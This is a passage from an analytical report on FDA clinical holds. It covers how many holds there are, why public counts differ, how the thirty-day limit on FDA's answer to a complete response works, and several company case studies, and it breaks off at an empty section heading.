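The 2023 study probably missed most holds on cell and gene therapies. It found 33 announced holds in three years, or 11 a year, but the FDA ordered 70 in 2022 alone, a figure Kweder and Hilscher take from Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. If 2022 was typical, the study captured about one hold in six. Kweder and Hilscher also estimate from public information that at least 136 cell and gene therapy trials went on hold between January 2020 and early 2024. That count covers a longer period, and a single hold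 can stop several trials, but the gap between 33 and 136 suggests that the total also depends on how thoroughly one searches.

Taking the denominator from another source makes the rate even more misleading. By 2023, the National Institutes of Health's register listed more than 5,000 ongoing or completed gene therapy trials. Dividing 33 by 5,000 gives less than 1%, for a period when CBER was putting up to a quarter of its new applications on hold.

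Kweder and Hilscher, MasterControl and CPHI Online all report that cell and gene therapies account for about 40% of FDA's clinical holds but only 2% of trials, a claim that seems to be wrong in a similar way. In FDA's totals for 2022, these therapies made up less than 10% of holds. The 40% is probably their share of announced holds, since their share in Venkatesh and Pacifici's list was also around 40%. The 2% is doubtful too, because it comes from a public register that includes trials abroad and studies of devices and behavior, which don't need an IND. Cell and gene therapies may well go on hold more often than other drugs, as CBER's 26% in 2021 suggests, but nobody can calculate how much more often from the 40% and the 2%.

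The announced samples in the table may also exaggerate the share of holds that involve harm, because companies may be more likely to announce those holds. Suppose FDA orders 100 holds in a year, 70 over gaps in new applications and 30 after a patient comes to harm. If companies announce seven of the 70 and 21 of the 30, a researcher relying on announcements would count 28 holds and conclude that 75% involved harm, when the true share is 30%. To correct the error, the researcher would need FDA's files to find out how often companies announce each kind of hold.

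Share prices probably add to the bias. Snyder and colleagues found that a toxicity hold cut the market value of small and medium-sized biotechnology companies by a median of 15%, while the median effect on large companies was zero. A company that stands to lose 15% of its value can hardly avoid announcing a hold, but a large company may decide that a hold on one early drug is too minor to mention. Small companies are therefore likely to be overrepresented among announced holds.

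Relying on announced holds could bias estimates of time on hold in either direction. Short holds are the easiest to keep quiet, so announced holds should tend to be longer. But they could also be shorter, because a small company whose share price has just fallen will answer FDA as fast as it can, while a university laboratory may wait until its next grant.

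## Annual numbers of holds since 2011

The *Wall Street Journal* and Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, each obtained yearly totals of clinical holds from FDA through Freedom of Information Act requests and published them in 2023. The two publications' totals differ, but both include unannounced holds on universities and private companies. A conference poster by Venkatesh and Pacifici tried to list every hold from January 2020 to January 2024 and found 94, according to CGTLive. The totals from FDA show at least five times that many in 2022 alone.

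The *Journal* reported 747 holds in 2022, according to Awesome Capital. Holds had averaged 557 a year between 2011 and 2016 and 664 a year over the next five years. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) cited the same averages in a letter to Peter Marks, then director of CBER, but started the earlier period in 2012.

Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) gives lower numbers but reports CDER and CBER separately. CDER's 2022 figure covers the fiscal year, which ended that September, while CBER's figures cover calendar years.

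| Year | CDER | CBER: cell and gene therapies | CBER: other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 198 | not given | not given |
| 2018 | 234 | 147 | not given |
| 2020 | not given | not given | 95 |
| 2022 | 380 | 70 | 45 |
| 2023, to August | not given | 40 | 25 |

CDER imposed 380 holds in 2022 (259 full and 121 partial), its highest total in twelve years and nearly twice the low of 2012. At CBER, holds on cell and gene therapies fell by half from their 2018 peak. Holds on CBER's other products peaked in 2020, perhaps because of the rush of COVID-19 vaccine trials, and had also halved by 2022. At its pace in the first eight months of 2023, CBER would have imposed about 98 holds that year, down from 115 in 2022.

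### Two totals for 2022

Pink Sheet's figures for the two centers add up to 495 holds in 2022. The *Journal*'s total is 252 higher, or about 50% more.

The difference between fiscal and calendar years can't explain the gap. It affects only three months of CDER's count, and CDER was ordering about 95 holds a quarter. Partial holds don't explain it either, because Pink Sheet's total for CDER already includes them.

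The figures also disagree for years before 2022. In Pink Sheet's data, the highest annual totals are 380 for CDER, 147 for CBER's cell and gene therapies, and 95 for everything else at CBER. Even if all three peaks had fallen in the same year, they would add up to 622 holds, which is fewer than the *Journal*'s average of 664 a year for the five years to 2021. The two publications must therefore have received counts of different things.

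The *Journal*'s data may count some holds more than once. FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018) allows CDER to replace a full hold with a partial one, so a single problem can produce two hold orders. FDA may also keep a hold in place after an inadequate response, and a database might record that as another hold. But sponsors sent FDA only 344 responses to holds in fiscal year 2022, and FDA would have had to reject nearly three quarters of them for such records to explain the gap, which seems too many.

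The *Journal*'s data might instead cover every hold in force during the year, including those imposed in earlier years. That could easily add 252 holds, because nearly half of the holds in the 2013 study lasted more than a year. Or the *Journal* may have counted holds on expanded access INDs, which CDER leaves out of its usual IND counts. Neither Awesome Capital nor the House letter explains what the *Journal* counted as a hold.

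Pink Sheet's figures are more useful for most purposes because they separate the centers and, for CDER in 2022, distinguish full holds from partial ones. Pink Sheet counted 70 holds on cell and gene therapies in 2022. That is 14% of its total for the year, or 9% of the *Journal*'s, not the 40% that the House letter repeats. The letter also puts CBER's share of all FDA holds at 90%, but it is 23% by Pink Sheet's figures.

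The letter cites Endpoints News' *Hold the phone, biopharma* (2022) for both percentages. The article covers a note by Michael Yee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, who saw a sharp rise in holds over the previous 18 to 24 months after a decade of little change. As an investment analyst, Yee most likely worked from company announcements. Representatives Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo were therefore worried about an increase in cell and gene therapy holds at a time when the number had fallen by half.

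### More holds or a higher risk of a hold

The number of trials has risen along with the number of holds, so the rise in holds does not by itself show that FDA has become stricter. The *Journal* found that holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021, while applications to run trials rose by 43%. This means there were about 16% more holds per application in 2021 than in 2014.

This comparison depends heavily on the choice of years. If the FDA had ordered 557 holds in 2014, the annual average for that period, a 66% increase would have brought the 2021 total to about 925, far above the 747 in 2022. So the number of holds was probably unusually low in 2014 or unusually high in 2021.

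The *Journal*'s multi-year averages are steadier, and they rose by only 19%. If applications grew at an even pace, they rose by about 32% between the midpoints of the two periods, so holds per application fell by about a tenth. The *Journal*'s data therefore don't show that a typical application became more likely to be put on hold.

The evidence for a higher risk is better at CDER, where holds rose by 62% between 2018 and fiscal year 2022. FDA can put any active IND on hold, so it is better to compare holds with the number of INDs with activity than with the number of new ones. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity Calendar Year 2019* lists 12,328 INDs, and the same report for 2021 lists 13,810, a rise of 12% in two years. If the number grew at the same pace from 2018 to 2022, CDER went from about 20 holds per thousand active INDs to about 26, an increase of nearly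 30%. Faster growth in the number of INDs would make that increase smaller, but it would have to be more than twice as fast to eliminate it.

CDER put 125 initial INDs on hold in fiscal year 2013. If its total number of holds that year was close to the 198 in 2012, about three in five came during the initial thirty-day review.

That share had probably changed by 2022. At the 2013 rate of 8.9%, even the 1,960 new INDs that CDER received in 2025 would lead to only 174 holds. Either CDER was putting new INDs on hold much more often in 2022 than in 2013, or more than half of its 380 holds were on older INDs. The first would make it harder for sponsors to start trials of new drugs, while the second would mean more interruptions to trials already under way. Guthrie and Eshoo asked CBER how many of its holds on cell and gene therapies were on original INDs and how many were on ongoing ones. The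 same figures from CDER would show which explanation is right.

CBER's hold rate clearly fell, from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2024. It was 22% in 2022 and 13% in 2023, according to RAPS. AgencyIQ's *Leaders at FDA share highlights and updates for drugs and biologics* reports rates of 30% to 33% in some recent years, presumably before 2021.

These rates are hard to reconcile with Pink Sheet's count. If CBER ordered 115 holds in 2022 and those were 22% of its INDs, it received only about 520 INDs. But Pink Sheet cites a trade group's figure of 666 INDs in 2020 for CBER's cell and gene therapy office alone. Applications may have dropped after 2020, or CBER may leave some kinds of IND out of its rate. Both sources show that holds at CBER were becoming less common.

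### The explanations on offer

Marks attributed the number of holds on cell and gene therapies to an increase in trials, many sponsors' inexperience, missing key information in some INDs, and CBER's workload. These are plausible reasons why CBER ordered more holds for its size than CDER did. They don't explain the rise in FDA's total, because CBER's holds were falling and the increase came from CDER.

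Christopher Joneckis, the CBER official who presented the center's hold rates, put some of the blame on sponsors. An internal CBER analysis found that sponsors were either not using the meetings it offered or ignoring the advice they received, according to AgencyIQ. Joneckis attributed the later fall in the hold rate to better use of early meetings, new procedures for imposing holds, and staff training. FDA introduced one kind of early meeting, called INTERACT, in 2018, the year holds on cell and gene therapies peaked.

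In Citeline's *US FDA Cell/Gene Therapy Office 'Aggressively Recruiting' Amid Reorg, Senior Staff Departures*, Marks suggests that more staff and a reorganized office could reduce holds on gene therapies. The March 2023 reorganization may have helped since then, but it came too late to explain the fall from 147 to 70.

CBER also piloted a new way of handling possible holds in 2023 and 2024. Tull, Boehmer and colleagues concluded in *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs* that the pilot reduced holds, according to Inside Health Policy. They were current and former FDA officials judging their own agency's work, and included Nicole Verdun, who had led the office for cell and gene therapies. The hold rate had started to fall before the pilot began, but much of the drop from 13% to 8.4% came while it was running, so the pilot may well have contributed.

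Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, gave Pink Sheet an explanation more critical of FDA. He said the agency used to let a trial begin if animal studies showed the drug was safe enough, and left questions about whether it worked until Phase 3. Now, he said, reviewers may start asking questions on the 29th day, and the sponsor ends up preparing something like a small marketing application to begin testing. After three to five rounds of questions, he said, some trials never come off hold.

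Scheineson also described a suspicion that FDA orders holds to get more time because the thirty-day review period is so short. Guthrie and Eshoo told CBER that it should not use holds for that purpose. If CDER's reviewers were doing so, the extra holds would mainly affect new INDs, and most would be full holds. In 2022, 68% of CDER's holds were full, which is partly consistent with this explanation. But Pink Sheet doesn't give the split for earlier years, so its figures can't show whether the share of full holds had grown.

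### Responses to holds since 2020

CDER does not seem to have released an annual total after fiscal 2022, and the last CBER count ends in August 2023. The best substitute is the number of sponsors' complete responses to holds. FDA tracks these because it has promised the industry, whose fees help fund reviews, that it will answer 90% of them within thirty days. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* gives the following combined numbers for the two centers.

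| Fiscal year | Responses to holds |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 261 |
| 2021 | 275 |
| 2022 | 344 |
| 2023 | 282 |
| 2024 | 288 |
| 2025 | 239 |

Responses peaked in the same year as CDER's holds. By fiscal year 2025, they had fallen 31%, to 18% below the average of the previous five years. Chance alone would rarely move a count that averages 290 by more than about 33 in either direction, so both the peak and the latest fall probably reflect real changes. The 2025 number is preliminary, but FDA usually revises such counts only slightly.

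However, fewer responses do not necessarily mean fewer holds. A sponsor that gives up sends no response, while one whose first response doesn't get the hold lifted may send two or three. In fiscal year 2022, FDA received about seven responses for every ten holds in Pink Sheet's total. If more sponsors abandoned their trials after that, responses would have fallen even if the number of holds had not. This is plausible because a company with no revenue can run out of money while it waits, and such companies started 68% of trials in 2025, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation.

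Responses also lag behind holds. FDA's fiscal year begins in October, so Marlow's hold in March and its response in July would fall in the same fiscal year. If FDA had ordered the hold in July, a response four months later would have counted toward the next fiscal year. A response in fiscal year 2023 may therefore answer a hold from the peak year or earlier. The count may also miss some university trials, because it covers only products under the fee program.

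Even if responses fell because there were fewer holds, CDER's holds may not have fallen at all between 2022 and 2024. If CBER's holds fell in line with its hold rate over that period, they would have dropped from 115 to about 44. At seven responses for every ten holds, that would mean about 50 fewer responses, close to the actual drop of 56.

The further drop in 2025 is harder to attribute to CBER, which was already imposing fewer holds by then. It doesn't reflect a shortage of applications either, since new INDs at CDER rose that year. The Reagan-Udall Foundation notes that FDA has lost about 20% of its workforce, which could either reduce or increase holds. Reviewers with less time may overlook some faults, but they may also order holds over problems they would otherwise have settled by phone. Holds across FDA probably peaked around 2022, but the evidence of a peak at CDER alone is weak.

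### Proposals for better records

The Reagan-Udall Foundation's 2026 report recommends that FDA and the industry do more to capture trends in decisions about INDs. Participants at its roundtable complained that different parts of FDA give sponsors inconsistent advice. They wanted the agency to track where its advice on a topic agrees or differs, and to look into reviewers' requests for data beyond the usual. They also proposed regular meetings on particular diseases or types of product, where sponsors and reviewers could compare experiences.

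The recommendation also supports BRIDGE, a platform for collecting sponsors' accounts of their dealings with FDA. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the trade association that paid for the roundtable, is building it. BRIDGE could reveal holds that private companies would never announce. But sponsors will choose whether to contribute, and those with a grievance may be the most likely to do so, so the platform could not produce a reliable hold rate. FDA's records could, but the recommendation does not include publishing yearly totals. Under a separate proposal in the report, FDA would regularly publish an anonymous list of common product quality problems and ways to fix them, which would help sponsors avoid holds but would not show how many there are.

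In 2017, former FDA deputy commissioner Joshua Sharfstein and several colleagues proposed that the FDA disclose every hold and explain its reasons within ten days of imposing or lifting one, according to Awesome Capital. Anyone could then count holds and measure how long they last. Sponsors would lose some confidentiality, but most listed companies already announce their important holds, and investors can pay for services that collect the announcements.

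Better records of holds would also help FDA judge its own reforms. FDA proposed the Expedited IND Pilot in June 2026 partly to reduce holds, according to Cooley. Outside research institutions would advise sponsors on the animal studies, the trial plan and product quality. To judge whether this reduces holds, FDA would need to compare the pilot's hold rate with the rate for similar applications outside the pilot in the same year. That comparison may still make the pilot look more effective than it is, because FDA selects the sponsors that take part.

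## The thirty-day limit on FDA's answer to a complete response

FDA has thirty days to reply once a sponsor has answered every issue in a hold order. Congress set this limit in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. Before then, FDA's regulation gave no deadline, so a sponsor could wait indefinitely for a reply. The limit covers only one step in lifting a hold, and FDA decides when the thirty days begin.

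### The statute and the regulation

The limit is in section 505(i)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the U.S. Code (2020) prints as section 355 of title 21. FDA may at any time prohibit a sponsor from conducting a trial, but it must confirm the decision in writing and specify the information it is based on. The sponsor may then ask FDA in writing to remove the hold, and the request must include "sufficient information to support the removal." FDA must give a written decision, with reasons, within thirty days of receiving the request.

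FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) added the deadline to the agency's own rules, effective April 1999. It also deleted a sentence that had allowed some trials to resume as soon as the sponsor made a correction, without word from FDA. The agency explained that the sentence did not reflect its practice, because it settles such problems by discussion and does not order a hold over them. The rules now require FDA's permission before any trial on hold can resume.

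The regulation and the statute set different conditions for starting the thirty days. The regulation, in eCFR's current text, requires a sponsor to request removal of the hold in writing and submit a complete response to the issues in the hold order. The statute requires a written request with sufficient information. It does not mention a complete response, although FDA's 1998 notice described the statute as if it did.

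The difference between the regulation and the statute could matter to a sponsor that leaves an issue unanswered. Suppose FDA holds a trial over five problems. The sponsor fixes four, ignores the fifth because it considers it trivial, and asks FDA to lift the hold. Under the regulation, FDA can call the response incomplete, and then it owes no decision within thirty days. Under the statute, the sponsor could argue that it had sent enough information to justify lifting the hold, and that FDA owed it a decision with reasons. Even if FDA refused, the sponsor would learn why the fifth problem mattered and have a decision to appeal.

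In most cases, though, the two tests will give the same result. A one-line letter asking FDA to lift a hold would not start the clock under either. It makes more sense to read the statute as requiring enough information for FDA to decide whether to lift the hold than as requiring a request strong enough to succeed. The stricter reading of "support the removal" could make the statute the harder test to meet. But FDA would then have to decide only the requests it was going to grant, and Congress's requirement that it give reasons for its decisions would be of little use.

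CBER and CDER define a complete response differently. Under CBER's staff procedure, *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026), a response is complete if it is adequate for deciding whether to lift or continue the hold. CDER's definition, in *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), is closer to the regulation. The sponsor must address every deficiency in the hold letter but need not have resolved them all. A sponsor that argues against doing another animal study has therefore addressed that deficiency, even if the reviewers still want the study.

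### From response to decision

FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000) advises sponsors to label a complete response as such in large, bold letters at the top of the cover letter and to leave out unrelated matters. The label doesn't start the thirty-day period, because FDA's reviewers decide whether the response is complete.

CDER staff must tell the sponsor within fourteen days if its response is incomplete. If Marlow had left the stability data for its new tablets out of the response it sent on 28 July, it should have heard by 11 August, and the thirty days would have started only when the missing data arrived. CBER allows up to thirty days for the same notice, so the sponsor of a gene therapy could wait a month to learn that FDA's thirty days to answer had not started.

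A sponsor can also lose time by sending more information during the review. FDA's reviewers may either read it in the time left or start a new thirty-day period. A company that gets a useful test result on day 20 therefore has to decide whether submitting it is worth the risk of a later answer.

The director of the reviewing division makes the final decision. FDA can lift the hold, replace a full hold with a partial one, or keep the hold in place. It may keep the hold because the response didn't resolve a problem or because reviewers found a new problem in the response. When a trial is already under way, CBER staff are supposed to give the response priority and try to settle any remaining issues with the sponsor before the thirty days run out.

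A sponsor that disagrees can ask FDA to reconsider, but few seem to do so formally. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* records only 16 agency responses to major disputes of every kind in fiscal year 2024, compared with 288 complete responses to holds. Sponsors may be reluctant to appeal against a division that will also review their later trials.

If FDA doesn't answer a complete response within thirty days, the hold stays in place. In the initial thirty-day review, by contrast, the trial may begin if FDA doesn't respond. A reviewer who runs out of time in the initial review must therefore either let the trial start or have the division order a hold, but one reviewing a complete response can take longer while the sponsor waits.

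When FDA expects to miss the deadline, its guidance requires it to telephone the sponsor, discuss progress and explain what it is doing to finish. CDER staff must also record the reason for the delay. These procedures set no second deadline and no penalty. Federal law lets courts order agencies to make overdue decisions, but a lawsuit would probably take longer than the review, and the order would require FDA only to answer, not to lift the hold.

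### How often FDA answers on time

The statute requires FDA to answer every qualifying request within thirty days. FDA's goal, agreed with the drug industry, is to do so for 90% of complete responses. The goal was 75% in fiscal year 1998, when the limit was new, and rose to its current level the following year.

| Fiscal year | Complete responses | Answered on time | Overdue | Pending, not yet due | On time so far |
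|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 288 | 263 | 25 | 0 | 91% |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 239 | 197 | 25 | 17 | 89% |

FDA met its goal in 2024, but 25 answers took longer than thirty days. The preliminary figure of 89% for 2025 excludes 17 answers that were not yet due. If FDA gave all 17 on time, it would reach 214 of 239, or 89.5%, just short of the 90% goal. FDA rounds this to 90% and considers the goal still achievable. The drop from 2024 is small enough to be due to chance.

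FDA gives about nine in ten answers on time, so the limit has some effect even though missing it carries no penalty. The figures don't show how late the overdue answers were. An answer on day 31 and one on day 90 both count as overdue, but the difference could matter a great deal to a small company. The figures also don't show how many holds FDA lifted, because a refusal on day 30 counts as an answer on time.

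The figures also leave out some sponsors' waits. A response that FDA judges incomplete doesn't start the thirty-day period, so FDA's answer to it can't count as late. In its 2000 guidance, FDA also limited the goal to commercial INDs. If the agency still counts this way, its figures exclude research INDs, which come mostly from universities and hospitals and accounted for about half of the initial holds in fiscal year 2013. The thirty-day limit applies to holds on research INDs too, but there is no published record of how often FDA meets it for them.

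The 90% goal is part of a user-fee program that expires in September 2027. FDA published proposed commitments for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). If Congress let the program lapse, the statutory limit would still apply, but FDA would lose fees that help pay the reviewers who have to meet it.

### How much of a hold the limit covers

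In the fiscal year 2013 study, the applications FDA released within a year had a median time on hold of 111 days. If a 111-day hold ended after a single complete response and FDA answered on time, FDA's review took at most thirty days, or 27% of the hold, and the sponsor took at least 81 days to prepare its response. FDA's share could be much larger if the sponsor had to respond more than once.

| Complete responses during a 111-day hold | Most days FDA could spend on timely reviews | Fewest days left for everything else |
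|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 81 |
| 2 | 60 | 51 |
| 3 | 90 | 21 |

The study did not divide time on hold between sponsors and FDA, so the split is unknown. Sponsors probably account for most of the time in a typical case. Three full reviews would leave a company only three weeks, which is hardly enough to reformulate a drug or run an animal study.

Sponsor's time also includes waiting that the sponsor can't control, such as Marlow's three-week wait for FDA's letter. In a 111-day hold with one complete response, the agency could spend thirty days on the letter and thirty on the review without missing a deadline, leaving the sponsor 51 days to work with the full explanation. The sponsor can start work earlier, because FDA must give a brief explanation when it orders the hold. But a company may not want to start an expensive study before it knows exactly what FDA wants.

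The sponsor may need to meet FDA before it can respond. FDA offers Type A meetings for stalled drug programs, which can include those on hold, and aims to schedule 90% of these meetings within thirty days. In fiscal year 2024, it did so for 114 of 144 meetings (79%). Any wait for a meeting adds to the time before a complete response, so it doesn't count toward the thirty-day limit on FDA's answer.

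Some sponsors also have to wait for a supplier. A company that makes an ingredient or component may keep its manufacturing details in a confidential "master file" at FDA, which the sponsor's IND refers to instead of including the details. If the file is inadequate, CBER's procedure lets staff tell the sponsor the general subject of the problem, but only the supplier learns the specifics. The sponsor can't finish its response until the supplier corrects the file and gives the sponsor a signed letter confirming the correction.

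Sponsors sometimes suspend a trial themselves after a patient falls ill, and CBER may then order a hold without first trying to resolve the problem. The days between the suspension and the order delay the trial but don't count as time on hold.

Reviews finished within thirty days can explain very little of the longest holds unless there were a great many rounds of review. In the 2013 study, FDA had not released 61 of the 125 applications after a year, and filling a year would take more than twelve consecutive full-length reviews. Unless FDA was extremely late, most of that time must have passed while sponsors prepared responses, during waits that the thirty-day limit does not cover, or after sponsors had given up on their projects.

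A shorter deadline would do little for most sponsors. Cutting the limit from thirty days to fifteen would shorten a 111-day hold with one complete response by at most fifteen days, or 14%. It would help more in simple cases. The shortest hold in the 2013 study lasted 32 days, and FDA's review could have taken nearly all of it. For more difficult problems, a sponsor would gain more from a clear initial explanation that spared it a second round of review.

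### Repeated rounds of questions

Marc Scheineson complained of three to five rounds of questions without release from a hold, which the rules allow. FDA may continue a hold over a deficiency that it first identifies in the sponsor's response, and the rules set no limit on the number of rounds. Each complete response gives the agency another thirty days to answer, so a hold can last a year even if FDA meets every deadline.

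A second round may be needed even when FDA hasn't changed its demands, because the sponsor answered badly or its solution created a new problem, such as a reformulated tablet that releases the drug too quickly. But a reviewer may also raise a point that was visible in the original application. The thirty-day limit doesn't protect the sponsor from having to prepare another response in that case.

Three or more rounds are probably not typical, since FDA received only about seven complete responses for every ten holds in fiscal year 2022. If every response had come from a hold with at least three rounds, those holds would have made up at most 23% of the total. If the response count covers only commercial INDs, and these accounted for half of the holds, the share would still be under half. The real share must be lower, because some sponsors needed only one response.

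This calculation is rough, partly because responses lag behind holds. It also leaves out responses that FDA judged incomplete and questions that reviewers asked before ordering the hold, though a sponsor might well count both as rounds. Scheineson could be right about a minority of trials, which would also be the trials most likely to need a lawyer.

FDA's 2018 manual for CDER says reviewers should generally not raise the kind of deficiency that matters for a marketing application early in a drug's development. Scheineson likened the process to preparing a small marketing application, so either some reviewers ignore the manual or Scheineson disagrees with FDA about what an early trial needs.

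CBER has partly addressed his criticism of questions that arrive on the 29th day. Since December 2023, its procedure has called for staff to request any further information by day 21, if resources allow. That leaves nine days for the sponsor to reply and for FDA to read the answer, which may be enough to correct a protocol but not to repeat a laboratory test. CDER's manual sets no date for these requests.

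FDA defended its approach to holds long before these complaints, in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. Commenters had asked for a right to speak to the responsible official before a hold took effect. One had proposed that no hold take effect until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, unless participants' safety or rights were at stake. FDA replied that its procedures had to suit a system that gives reviewers little time, because a trial may start thirty days after the agency receives the application and may change significantly once it is under way.

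Participant safety is a good reason to let FDA order a hold quickly. If a hold had to wait for an appeal, participants could take the drug while officials were still arguing about whether it was safe. This reason is weaker for new questions in a second or third round, when the trial has already stopped and can't restart by default. Even then, FDA should not have to ignore a danger because its reviewers missed it the first time. A ban on new issues would protect sponsors from delay by putting participants at risk. Requiring FDA to explain why it had not raised a new issue earlier would discourage careless first reviews without forcing it to let an unsafe trial proceed.

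The Reagan-Udall Foundation's 2026 report includes a proposal that FDA give written reasons for holds. Since the law already requires a written explanation within thirty days, the proposal would help mainly if the reasons came sooner or in more detail. A sponsor that knew exactly which data would satisfy FDA would be less likely to need a second response.

Participants at the foundation's roundtable wanted to give holds before the first dose a milder name, "notice of additional information required." The statute defines a clinical hold by its effect, as a prohibition on conducting the trial, so a notice that kept a trial from starting would still be a clinical hold in law. The sponsor could still demand a decision within thirty days.

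## Individual holds from order to release

The eight holds below illustrate how holds unfold and show roughly what sponsors did during them, which yearly totals and medians leave out. They differ widely in cause, and they became public because companies announced them. They are not a guide to how long an average hold lasts.

| Drug | FDA's concern | Hold announced | Release reported | Length | Left after one 30-day review |
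|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarepta's Duchenne gene therapy | Impurity in an ingredient | July 2018 | September 2018 | About 2 months | About 1 month |
| GH-001 | Missing tests | 2023 | 5 January 2026 | More than 2 years | At least 23 months |
| BMF-219 | Possible liver damage | 7 June 2024 | 27 September 2024 | 112 days | 82 days |
| Zelnecirnon | Liver failure in one patient | 20 February 2024 | Never | 265 days to the program's end | – |
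| ARD-101 | Abnormal heart readings | 14 May 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 162 days | 132 days |
| RGX-111 | Brain tumor in one child | 28 January 2026 | None by 24 August 2026 | At least 208 days | – |
| RGX-121, first hold | Similarity to RGX-111 | 28 January 2026 | 14 May 2026 | Up to about 106 days | Up to about 76 days |
| RGX-121, second hold | Growths on spine scans | 24 August 2026 | – | – | – |

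The dates come from announcements or press reports, and FDA's order or release usually came a little earlier. Companies often tell investors when a hold starts and ends but not when they sent the complete response, so the exact split between the sponsor's time and FDA's time is missing for all eight holds. The last column gives a rough estimate of the sponsor's time by subtracting thirty days from the length of the hold, assuming FDA received one complete response and took its full thirty days to answer.

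### Missing tests and an impure ingredient

GH-001 is an inhaled psychedelic for depression that other treatments have not relieved. Its developer, GH Research, told investors in 2023 that the FDA had put the drug's IND on hold for lack of information. The FDA wanted further inhalation studies in animals and more evidence that the inhaler worked as designed.

This was by far the longest of the holds that ended in release. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*, a running list of news stories, dates the report of the release to 5 January 2026. Even a full thirty-day review would account for only about 4% of the hold. Supplying a missing test can take a long time because the sponsor has to design the study, expose the animals, examine their tissue and write up the results before it can respond to the FDA.

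FDA's hold applied in the United States, and GH Research kept testing GH-001 in Europe. After the hold was lifted, the company still planned to meet FDA about the design of a large American trial, according to BioWorld. The time on hold is therefore a poor measure of how much the hold delayed the drug's development, because it overstates the delay to research that continued abroad and leaves out the planning that followed release.

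Sarepta's hold shows that a manufacturing fault can take much less time to fix. In July 2018, the company announced that FDA had stopped an early trial of its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. A plasmid from an outside supplier contained a trace of stray DNA. Plasmids are rings of DNA that manufacturers use to make the virus that carries the gene. The response included an audit of the supplier and a commitment to use a higher grade of plasmid in future batches. FDA lifted the hold in September.

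Sarepta's hold was far shorter than the 8.4 months that product quality holds on cell and gene therapies averaged in the 2023 study, probably because the fault was easy to locate and a better ingredient was available. If Sarepta had needed to invent a new test or show that a redesigned process gave the same product, two months would hardly have been enough. FDA's review could have taken up to half of this hold, so a faster review could have shortened it considerably.

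### Two drugs and the liver

In June 2024, FDA imposed a full hold on Biomea Fusion's testing of BMF-219 in people with type 1 and type 2 diabetes, after blood tests suggested possible liver damage. FDA lifted the hold 112 days later, BioWorld reported. It quoted the company's chief executive, Thomas Butler, as saying that none of the abnormal results had confirmed serious liver injury and that a safety review of the trial was encouraging.

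By this account, the company spent most of the hold working through data it already had. Abnormal liver readings can come from the drug, another medicine, or an unrelated cause such as a viral infection. Finding the cause requires reviewing patients one at a time, which is slow but needs no new animal study. Butler had reason to present the outcome favorably, and FDA has not published its reasoning. The lifting of the hold shows only that FDA found the remaining risk acceptable for the trial Biomea proposed.

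Rapt Therapeutics was testing its drug zelnecirnon in mid-stage trials for eczema and asthma when one patient in the eczema trial suffered liver failure. The FDA put both trials on hold in February 2024, a few months before Rapt expected its main results. In November, 265 days into the hold, the company stopped developing the drug for both diseases.

The outcomes probably differed because Biomea could argue that nobody had been seriously hurt, while Rapt had to explain a life-threatening injury. A single case of liver failure may not be enough to show whether the drug caused it, and a company can't safely repeat the experiment to find out. The FDA has thirty days to answer a complete response, but if Rapt never sent one, that limit never applied. An average based on released holds would exclude zelnecirnon, even though its hold had lasted more than twice as long as BMF-219's when its program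 ended.

A trial in which a patient dies may also either end or resume. Orum Therapeutics ended its American trial of a cancer drug in April 2025, five months after it first reported a patient's death. Rocket Pharmaceuticals' trial of a gene therapy for a rare heart disease was paused after a death in May 2025. Rocket's chief executive told BioWorld that the company was investigating how the treatment might have had an "unexpected and paradoxical" effect. The FDA let the trial resume in August 2025 at a lower dose.

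### A trial that stopped before the order

Aardvark Therapeutics stopped its trials of ARD-101, a drug for Prader-Willi syndrome, well before FDA told it to. The syndrome is a rare inherited disorder that causes constant hunger. According to company statements quoted by the law firm Glancy Law, Aardvark paused its Phase 3 trial on 27 February 2026 because of heart findings in a separate study of healthy volunteers. Lobo, in *Heart data prompts FDA to halt trial of Prader-Willi syndrome drug ARD-101*, describes the abnormalities as reversible and notes that the volunteers had taken a higher dose than the patients. BioSpace adds that heart scans suggested the heart might be pumping less efficiently.

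The FDA imposed a full hold 76 days after the pause. The hold covered every study of the drug, including an extension in which patients from the Phase 3 trial could keep taking it. The FDA lifted the hold in October, 162 days after imposing it.

| Period | Days | Who had stopped the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 14 May | 76 | Aardvark |
| 14 May to 23 October | 162 | FDA |
| Total | 238 | |

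A study of time on hold would record 162 days for Aardvark and miss nearly a third of the 238-day interruption. The hold also can't be blamed for all 162 days, because Aardvark had good reasons to keep its trials stopped while it investigated the heart findings and would probably have done so for some time without an order. FDA's order did take away the company's freedom to decide when to restart.

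When the FDA imposed the hold, Aardvark planned to unblind the data it had collected so far to judge whether the drug had a future, MedCity News (2026) reported. Until then, neither patients nor researchers were supposed to know who was taking ARD-101 and who was taking a placebo. Unblinding lets a company compare heart readings in the two groups directly, but a trial whose results the company has already seen provides weaker evidence of whether a drug works. A hold that leads to unblinding can therefore harm a late-stage trial beyond delaying it.

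FDA lifted the hold after the other studies, on cardiac safety, found no events at therapeutic doses, according to The Biotech Times' *Aardvark Therapeutics wins FDA lift of ARD-101 clinical hold* (2026). This is consistent with the original finding, which came from doses above the one meant for patients. ARD-101 may still affect the heart at high doses, but FDA seems to have accepted that the patients' dose was far enough below them. That margin matters for how doctors run the trial and for what happens if a patient takes too much.

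### One tumor and two holds

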